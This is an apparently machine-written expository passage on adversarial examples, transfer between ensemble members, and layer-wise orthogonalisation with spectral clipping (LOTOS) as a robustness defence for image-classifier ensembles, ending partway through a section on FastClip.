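# Orthogonal subspace regularisation in neural network ensembles, and whether diversity improves adversarial robustness

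## Background: adversarial examples, ensembles and singular vectors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several neural networks, called its members, into one prediction. Ensembles are often more accurate than a single network, and they seem to offer some protection against deliberate attack because an attacker has to mislead the group, not just one model. That protection is weak if the members all make the same mistakes. Orthogonal subspace regularisation trains the members to differ by adding a penalty when matching layers in different members respond strongly to the same input directions. *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) introduced its main version, LOTOS (Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles).

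### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

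The formal definition in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, starts from a classifier that gives each class $k$ a score $g_k$, and an image $x$ that it correctly puts in class $c$. A valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value; under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is Euclidean length. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A robustness figure means little without its norm and budget, and budgets vary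 a good deal between papers. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues mostly use 0.04, about 10 steps, while Yu, Gao and Xu's paper on attacking ensembles, *MORA*, mostly uses 0.01, about 2.5 steps.

Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows every parameter of the target, which for an ensemble means every parameter of every member. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a separate substitute model and uses them against the target. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack tested and 64% against transfer attacks. Testing a defence only against transfer attacks can therefore overstate its robustness.

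The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps guided by the input gradient, the direction in input space along which the model's loss rises fastest, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the true label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the pull back.

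Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, and a model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against a model as it learns, usually with PGD, and trains the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with an attacker inside and a defender outside,

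$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Papers differ on the denominator. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues count only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the transfer attack, while Yu and colleagues report accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 450 of those 900, its robust accuracy is 50% by the first method and 45% by the second.

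Robust accuracy is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Croce and Hein describe a published defence whose output scores were so large that its gradient rounded to zero in almost every coordinate, which left PGD without a useful gradient. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the model's decisions, and revealed a much lower robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

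Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best model trained without regard to attacks reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On average, the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still attributes most of the field's strongest results to adversarial training and to purification, which cleans an image before classifying it. The paper's own network uses neither and scores 76.63%, but it is randomised and needs a different version of AutoAttack, so the figure is not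 directly comparable with RobustBench scores. Ensembles are appealing largely because they might improve robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Combining the members

A classifier first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Yu and colleagues write the output of an ensemble of $M$ members $f_1, \dots, f_M$ as

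$$f_E(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{ens}(f_m(x)),$$

where $f_m(x)$ is the vector of logits from member $m$. If $\mathrm{ens}$ is softmax, the ensemble averages probabilities. If $\mathrm{ens}$ leaves its input alone, the ensemble averages logits. If it puts a one at the highest-scoring class and zeros elsewhere, the members vote.

Majority voting, probability averaging and logit averaging can give different answers. Suppose three members are choosing between cat and dog, and the cat logit is 6 higher than the dog logit in one member and 2 lower in each of the other two. Majority voting picks dog, two to one. Probability averaging also picks dog, because the average probability of cat is about 41%. Logit averaging picks cat, because the average logit difference, $(6-2-2)/3$, is positive. Logits are unbounded, unlike probabilities, so a single very confident member can outweigh the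 others under logit averaging.

Combining the members' predictions by voting gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually changes no votes. The attacker has to replace the vote with a smooth approximation. The papers proposing the ensemble defences that Yu and colleagues tested had all reported robustness under averaged probabilities.

### The transferability rate

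To say how far two members share their weaknesses, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues use a conditional probability. Let $x'$ be the adversarial example that an attack on model $F$ computes from an image $x$ with label $y$. The transferability rate from $F$ to a second model $G$ is

$$T(F \to G) = P\big[\,G(x') \neq y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x') \neq y\,\big].$$

It is the share of images whose altered version also fools $G$, among those that both models classify correctly and for which the attack on $F$ succeeds.

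Earlier work used the joint probability that both models classify an image correctly and the attack fools both. This probability depends on the models' accuracy and on how easily the attack fools $F$, as well as on transfer. Suppose both models classify 900 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools $F$ on 800 of those, and 400 of the 800 also fool $G$. The transferability rate, which is the share of examples fooling $F$ that also fool $G$, is 50%, and the joint probability is 40%. If $F$ becomes harder to attack, so that the attack fools it on only 200 images, 120 of which also fool $G$, the joint probability drops to 12% but the transferability rate rises to 60%. The conditional measure is therefore needed to distinguish the two effects when a method changes both the robustness of the ensemble members and their similarity.

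The transfer rate between two models depends on which one the adversarial examples are computed on. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small digit classifiers of different sizes on the same images. Examples computed on the smaller one caused 26.2% errors on the larger, while examples computed on the larger caused only 6.25% errors on the smaller. For a whole ensemble, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues average the rate over all ordered pairs of members. They also warn that a low rate alone does not make an ensemble robust. The rate does not measure how easily each member is fooled by examples computed on it, and a white-box attacker can compute examples directly against the ensemble's combined output.

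### What a layer does to a small change

Most layers in an image classifier multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights, and convolutional layers do so too, with a large and highly patterned matrix. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $A = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. The right singular vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the input space, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are the corresponding output directions. The singular values $\sigma_i$, listed from largest to smallest, are the factors by which $A$ stretches each $v_i$. For example, $A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ stretches $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ by $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ by $\sigma_2 = 1$. The input and output directions are the same here because $A$ is symmetric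 and has positive eigenvalues, but in general they differ.

If an attacker changes the input by a vector of length 0.1 along $v_1$, roughly $(0.071, 0.071)$, the output moves by roughly $(0.212, 0.212)$, a length of 0.3. A change of the same length along $v_2$ moves the output by only 0.1, and the change $(0.1, 0)$, which mixes the two directions, moves it by about 0.22. No change of this length moves the output further than the one along $v_1$. The top-$k$ subspace of a layer is the space spanned by its $k$ most stretched input directions, so for $k=1$ in this example it is the line through the origin and $(1,1)$.

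The largest singular value, 3, is the spectral norm of $A$. It is also the layer's Lipschitz constant: a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs, so $L$ caps how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. For layers in sequence the caps multiply, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, provided that the functions between the layers do not stretch anything themselves (the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not).

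The product is often a very loose bound. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. Clipping keeps the bounds low by holding each layer's spectral norm near a chosen value $C$ during training. Even $C = 1$ does not guarantee a bound of 1 for a network with residual blocks, which add their input back to their output. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by one plus the constant of the part inside it, which gives 2 in this case. ResNet-18, a network common in ensemble experiments, has eight of these blocks, so its bound can reach $2^8 = 256$ even before counting its normalisation layers.

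This picture applies to attacks with two cautions. First, spectral norms measure Euclidean length, while most of the experiments use $\ell_\infty$ budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 0.04 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 2.2. Second, the direction that a layer stretches most may not be the one that changes the network's answer, because the top singular vector belongs to a single layer and is the same for every image, while the input gradient depends on the image and on all the layers together.

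### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

Much of the literature on orthogonal layers concerns the inside of one layer. If the rows of a square weight matrix are at right angles and have length one, the layer preserves the length of every input and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

is such a layer. Luo and colleagues review several ways to obtain this property, among them Parseval networks, which penalise the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. None of this makes two networks differ. If both contain $R$, each layer is perfectly orthogonal in itself and the two respond identically to every perturbation.

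Orthogonal subspace regularisation concerns the relation between layers in different networks, as Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues point out. Put $A$ in one member and

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

in the same place in another. Neither matrix has orthogonal rows. But $B$ stretches $(1,-1)$ by 3 and $(1,1)$ by 1, the reverse of $A$, so the attacker's best direction against one layer is the worst against the other.

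| Perturbation of length 0.1 | Output change in $A$ | Output change in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| along $(1,1)$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| along $(1,-1)$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| along $(1,0)$ | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If the layers were fully orthogonal, each 0.10 would be zero. These two matrices cannot be fully orthogonal because each stretches every direction by a factor of at least 1. The last row also shows that a perturbation mixing the two top directions moves both outputs by a fair amount, even though those directions are at right angles.

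## Why separately trained networks are fooled by the same inputs

The case for a diverse ensemble starts with the arithmetic of voting. Suppose an attack fools each member on 30% of images and the members fail independently of one another. A majority vote of three fails when at least two members fail, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216 .$$

With nine members the vote fails about 9.9% of the time, and the rate keeps falling as the ensemble grows. But if the attack fools each member more than half the time, adding members makes the vote fail more often. If each member fails independently with probability 0.84, a vote of three fails about 93% of the time and a vote of nine about 99%. If all the members failed on the same images, the vote would fail only 84% of the time, so independence makes the ensemble less robust in this case. Voting among diverse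 members helps only if each member already withstands the attack on most images.

### What the voting theorems assume

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove general versions of this calculation. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one, and the theorems concern a majority vote of $M$ such models, with $M$ odd. The attack changes each input $x$ by some $\delta(x)$, the same for every member, and each member misclassifies the result with probability at most $p$, where $p < 1/2$. If the failures are independent,

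$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big)^M .$$

The quantity in brackets is below 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows. But the bound is loose. For nine members and $p = 0.3$, it gives 46%, while the true value is 9.9%.

A companion theorem drops independence and assumes only that the correlation between any two members' failures is at most $\rho$:

$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(M-1)\rho]}{p(1-p)\,[1+(M-1)\rho] + M\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2} .$$

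If $\rho$ is above zero, this bound does not approach zero as the ensemble grows. With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it levels off at about 34%, which is above the 30% failure rate of a single member. It levels off below 30% only if $\rho$ is under about 0.08. The actual failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but correlated failures can also make a vote worse than a single member. Suppose an attack fools exactly two of three members on 45% of images, with each pair fooled equally often, and fools none on the rest. Each member then fails on 30% of images, while the vote fails on 45%.

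An attacker who knows the whole ensemble will look for perturbations of this kind. The theorems allow for that, since $\delta$ can be any rule, including one that the attacker chose for all the members together. But $p$ and $\rho$ describe how the members behave under one attack, so low values under a transfer attack don't imply low values under a white-box attack on the vote.

Even an attack aimed at only one member breaks the premise. White-box attacks usually fool an undefended target almost every time, so that member's failure probability is close to 1. If the other two members of a three-member ensemble then fail independently with probability 0.3, the vote fails whenever at least one of them does, which is $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ of the time. With nine members, the vote fails about 19% of the time, roughly double the simple calculation's result.

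Hsu and colleagues tested the premises only in part. With small decision trees, they searched exhaustively for inputs that fooled up to ten trees at once, and the attack grew weaker as they added trees. A majority vote is easier to attack, because fooling just over half the trees is enough. They also took ten image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and attacked them one at a time with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 44.0% on the attacked model and to an average of 61.7% on the other nine. Two-thirds of the loss of accuracy therefore carried over to models the attack had not used, although Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer. The ten models shared a frozen image-processing network, which probably explains some of the transfer. But networks that share no weights are also fooled by the same inputs, and researchers have offered several explanations.

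### Shared adversarial directions

The geometric explanation comes from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). Around a given image, the directions that fool a network form a space of many dimensions, and the more dimensions that space has in each network, the more likely two networks are to share some of these directions.

To count the dimensions, they looked for mutually orthogonal perturbations that all cause an error. To first order, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the input gradient $g$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|$. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of that rise is enough for a misclassification. They prove that the largest number of such perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, as long as the input has that many dimensions. If half the rise is enough, there are four, each at 60 degrees to the gradient.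 For a fixed rise needed to cause an error, the number grows with the square of $\varepsilon$. Two orthogonal perturbations can therefore both fool the same network.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 orthogonal adversarial directions per image on one network, 25 of which also fooled the other. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the type that most image ensembles use, the averages were only 15 and 2, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The allowed perturbations were large. An $\ell_2$ length of 5 on a digit image is a typical change of about 0.18 per pixel, three times what Szegedy and colleagues needed.

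Tramèr and colleagues also measured how close the networks' decision boundaries lie. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they crossed the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the distance to a second network's boundary differed by only 0.32 on average. An attacker who goes about a fifth farther than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool both. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though both were vulnerable to direct attack.

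*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still uses overlapping adversarial subspaces as a working explanation, and concludes that testing a system against every intersection of these subspaces may be infeasible. Direct measurements do not always find much overlap. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studies networks that predict brain responses to images, and measures the angles between the best-matched directions in their adversarial subspaces. The subspaces were largely distinct, though attacks transferred somewhat more among networks trained to be robust.

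*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a condition under which two models must share most of their $k$ most sensitive input directions at an image. Roughly, the difference between their local sensitivities must be small compared with the gap between the $k$-th largest sensitivity and the next. The result applies to networks that already behave alike near the image, and does not establish how often separately trained networks do.

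### Features that networks learn in common

The geometry describes the overlap without saying where it comes from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

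$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 ,$$

where $\rho$ now measures usefulness, not correlation between members. A useful feature is non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 ,$$

where $S$ is again the set of changes that the budget allows. The attacker can then turn evidence for the right class into evidence against it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, fragile or not. Since these features belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data will tend to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature for one network will reverse it for the others.

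To show that such features exist, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. When the target classes were random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the target from the true class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

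They then trained five network designs on the harder set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. Five designs are not many, but the result is what we would expect if the networks shared features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% and 33.4%. They argue that shared features explain only some adversarial examples, and that others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots specific to one trained network. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting point, and measured how far each successful attack shifted the four networks' average output. They divided this shift by the usual difference in output between images of the two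 classes concerned. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a result below 0.1, meaning that the attack hardly affected the other networks.

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

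For standard networks, whether an attack is specific to one network depends largely on the budget. At the budget that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues mostly use, about 10/255, almost every attack of this kind would draw on shared features, while at Yu and colleagues' 2.5/255, roughly half would be specific to one network. A method that removes only network-specific weaknesses could therefore look effective at the smaller budget and do little at the larger one. However, the measure only records a shift in the average output, which need not be large enough to change any network's answer.

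Adversarial training seems to leave a larger proportion of shared weaknesses when networks are compared at similar attack difficulty. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network keeps 61.6% accuracy, and 36.6% of the attacks on it are network-specific. The standard network keeps a similar 66.5% at 1/255, where the network-specific share is 64.3%. Comparing both networks at 8/255 gives the opposite result, with a much larger network-specific share for the adversarially trained network. That comparison is less fair because the standard network keeps only 0.7% accuracy at that attack size.

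Other recent papers support this conclusion. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained networks rely more on whole objects, so perturbations computed on them disrupt visual concepts that many networks use, while perturbations computed on a standard network are more specific to that network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which pixels most affect each network's loss, and in which direction. The maps were noisy and agreed weakly for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they concentrated on the same parts of the image, even across different designs. Making each ensemble member harder to fool can therefore make the members more alike, and Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report a similar tension for clipping.

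Separately developed language models also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the 71-model comparison and 42.3% of the time in the 349-model comparison. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 12.7%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Some of this agreement may only reflect questions with one tempting wrong answer. The figures show that separate training, even by different companies, does not ensure that models fail independently, but they do not measure vulnerability to attack, because nobody had searched for inputs that cause these errors.

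### Transfer between nearly orthogonal gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives reason to doubt that making the members' input gradients orthogonal would reduce the transfer that shared directions may cause. It compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The networks' gradients were already nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine between any two networks of 0.01 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At a cosine of 0.02, a small step along one network's gradient raises the other's loss by only 2% as much as an equal step along the other's own gradient.

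Adversarial examples still transferred between networks when the changes to the image were large enough. With a typical change of about 23 out of 255 per pixel value, examples computed on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. They did so at most 16% of the time when the typical change was 1.2 to 1.6. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a typical change of at most 8, which is between these two sizes.

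Liu and colleagues argue that the gradient describes the loss only very near the image, while transfer also depends on where the decision boundaries lie further out. On a plane through one image, containing one network's gradient and a random direction, they mapped the region that each of five networks classified correctly. The five regions had nearly the same boundaries. This is weak evidence because it comes from one plane through one image, but it is consistent with the distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured on digits. The gradients were also more closely related than their small cosines suggest. Two random directions in a space as large as a typical ImageNet input have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, so an average of 0.01 to 0.04 is a small but real alignment.

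Adversarial examples also transfer poorly between newer networks at small budgets. Wang and colleagues computed examples on a standard ResNet-50 and tried them on three standard networks of other designs. Plain PGD fooled ResNet-50 every time, but it fooled the other networks only 2.8% of the time at 4/255 and 6.2% at 16/255. The strongest attack designed for transfer fooled them 14.3% and 71.9% of the time at the same budgets. Low transfer under plain PGD can therefore be due to the attack as much as to the networks. The members of an ensemble also usually share a design and a training set, so they should be more alike than these four networks.

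The ImageNet cosines suggest that separately trained networks may already have nearly orthogonal gradients, in which case a penalty that only enforces orthogonality would change little. Training for orthogonality can still matter where gradients would otherwise align. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a median transfer rate of 17% between digit classifiers trained to have perpendicular gradients, against 92% between those trained to have parallel ones. Because the parallel pairs were deliberately trained to be alike, the comparison does not show how much orthogonality adds to ordinary separate training. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also found less transfer after training a network's gradients away from a reference model's.

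Orthogonality also gives limited protection against an attacker who targets several members at once. If two members have orthogonal gradients of equal length, a small step in the direction midway between the gradients raises each member's loss by $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, as much as a step of the same size aimed at that member alone. The attacker can make up the difference with a step about 1.4 times as large. The layers $A$ and $B$ in the earlier example had the same weakness.

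Liu and colleagues tried such a joint attack on their five nearly orthogonal networks. They computed perturbations against four of them together and applied these to the fifth, which misclassified between 94% and 100% of the images. The typical change to an image was about 17, compared with 23 in their single-network attack. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* later linked such success to perturbations that lie close to a local optimum of every attacked network and in a region where the loss is flat.

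*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that differences inside separately trained networks may have no effect on whether the same inputs fool them. It studies networks that store features along overlapping internal directions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. How the features overlap depends on the correlations in the training data. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 98% of the time when all the features were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated. The paper also proves that rotating a network's entire internal representation does not change its best attack directions in input space.

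*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reaches a matching result by comparing attacks on the input with attacks on the internal representation. When two networks compute the same function with different internal representations, input attacks transfer perfectly between them, but representation attacks almost never do. A penalty on inner layers can therefore make two ensemble members' representations very different while the same images still fool both.

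## Penalising overlap between the layers of different members

Clipping limits how far a small change to the input can move a network's output, so clipping every member should make an ensemble harder to fool. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues found that as they clipped the members more tightly, each one became more robust on its own, but an adversarial example that fooled one member became more likely to fool the others. Clipped ensembles still beat unclipped ones in most of their tests. LOTOS keeps the clipping and adds a penalty that makes the members less alike.

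### How clipping affects transfer

In their main experiment, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Some ensembles had no clipping, and the others had the same clipping value $C$ in every convolutional and fully connected layer. They attacked each member with 50 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 and tested the resulting images on the other two members. They repeated this with three ensembles trained from different random starting points. At lower values of $C$, each member had higher robust accuracy, but attacks transferred more often between members.

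They plot these results as curves, but give numbers for a related experiment in which they computed adversarial examples on a separately trained source network and applied them to a whole ensemble. They report one minus the transferability rate, and the table shows the transferability rate itself.

| Source network | Transfer to an unclipped ensemble | Transfer to an ensemble with $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|
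| Unclipped | 80.7% | 61.0% |
| $C=1.5$ | 86.9% | 80.2% |
| $C=1.2$ | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| $C=1.0$ | 86.4% | 86.1% |
| $C=0.8$ | 84.3% | 87.1% |

Members of the same ensemble all have the same clipping, so the closest comparison is between pairs of networks that are clipped alike. Transfer is 80.7% when neither network is clipped and 86.1% when both are clipped with $C=1$. Clipping only the target reduces transfer to 61.0%, while clipping only the source raises it to 86.4%. Clipped networks therefore resist examples from unclipped networks fairly well, but examples computed on a clipped network work well against both kinds. Against the unclipped ensemble, however, transfer falls slightly as the source's $C$ drops from 1.5 to 0.8, so tighter clipping of the source does not always help the attacker.

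*LRS* (2023) describes a transfer attack that exploits this effect by training the substitute model to have a smaller Lipschitz constant near each image. PGD raised the loss less on these smoother substitutes than on ordinary ones, but the resulting examples raised the loss more on the target models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) relates transfer to both smoothness and the similarity between the gradients of the substitute and target models, so a smaller Lipschitz constant alone does not determine how much transfer to expect.

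Some of the measured increase may also arise because the transferability rate counts only images on which the attack fools the member it was computed on, and clipping changes which images those are. Suppose half the images are easy to attack and half are hard, and examples computed on one member fool a second member on 80% of the easy images and 40% of the hard ones. If the attack always fools the first member, the transferability rate is 60%. If clipping then protects the first member on all the hard images, only the easy ones count and the rate rises to 80%, even though the second member is no easier to fool on any given image. Measuring transfer on the same images with and without clipping would show how much of the increase is due to this selection, but Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues do not do this.

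### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant might raise transfer

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues had conjectured that clipping would raise transfer, and they support the conjecture with a short result, Proposition 3.3. Take two models $F$ and $G$ whose losses both have Lipschitz constant $L$ with respect to the input. Let $R_F$ and $R_G$ be their average losses on the original images, and let $R'_F$ and $R'_G$ be their average losses on adversarial examples computed on $F$, with changes of length at most $\varepsilon$. Then

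$$|R'_F - R'_G| \le 2L\varepsilon + |R_F - R_G| .$$

The proof takes a few lines. If an attack changes an image $x$ by $\delta$, with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, neither loss can move by more than $L\varepsilon$. So

$$\ell_F(x+\delta) \le \ell_F(x) + L\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_G(x+\delta) \ge \ell_G(x) - L\varepsilon ,$$

where $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ are the losses on a single image with its true label. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

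$$\ell_F(x+\delta) - \ell_G(x+\delta) \le \ell_F(x) - \ell_G(x) + 2L\varepsilon .$$

Averaging over the images gives one side of the result, and swapping $F$ and $G$ gives the other.

The argument for transfer is that a smaller $L$ forces the two average losses closer together on the same adversarial examples. If those examples give $F$ a high loss, they should also give $G$ a high loss, and $G$ will probably make mistakes on them. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues write only that a lower $L$ "might imply" more transfer. The first author's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), keeps the same wording.

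The caution is justified, because the proposition can hold even when the attack does not transfer. Suppose $F$ and $G$ start with the same average loss, and the attack raises $F$'s loss by $L\varepsilon$ while leaving $G$'s unchanged. The difference is then $L\varepsilon$, which is within the bound of $2L\varepsilon$ however small $L$ is. Halving $L$ halves the bound, but it also halves the largest increase the attack can cause in $F$'s loss. The proof does not depend on $\delta$ coming from an attack on $F$, so the same bound holds for random noise of the same length.

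Average losses can also hide differences between images. Two members could have equal average losses under attack while each fails badly on a different half of the images. The difference in the proposition would then be zero, even though the members would never fail on the same image, which is the kind of diversity an ensemble needs.

The bound is also loose at the budgets in the experiments. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 2.2. Even if a network's logits had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the usual classification loss could have a constant of up to $\sqrt2$, so $2L\varepsilon$ could reach about 6.3. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only about 2.3. The proposition therefore allows the two members to behave very differently, and the evidence that clipping raises transfer comes from the experiments.

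Another explanation from Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues is that clipping reduces the range of weights each member can learn, so members trained under the same limit are more likely to end up with similar weights and decision boundaries. They cite Wang and Farnia's *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), which found that adversarial examples from networks with controlled layer norms generalise better.

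The extra transfer from clipping can be useful in machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's unlearning method uses adversarial examples, and it works better when examples computed on the original model also fool a model retrained without that data.

### Finding and clipping the top direction

LOTOS has to compute the input direction that each layer stretches most and update it as the weights change. It does both with FastClip, a clipping method that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) introduced in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*.

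Computing the singular value decomposition directly would be far too slow for a convolutional layer. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3×3 filters, applied to a 32×32 image, has only 36,864 weights, but the matrix it represents has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. FastClip avoids building this matrix by using automatic differentiation, the standard tool for computing gradients during training.

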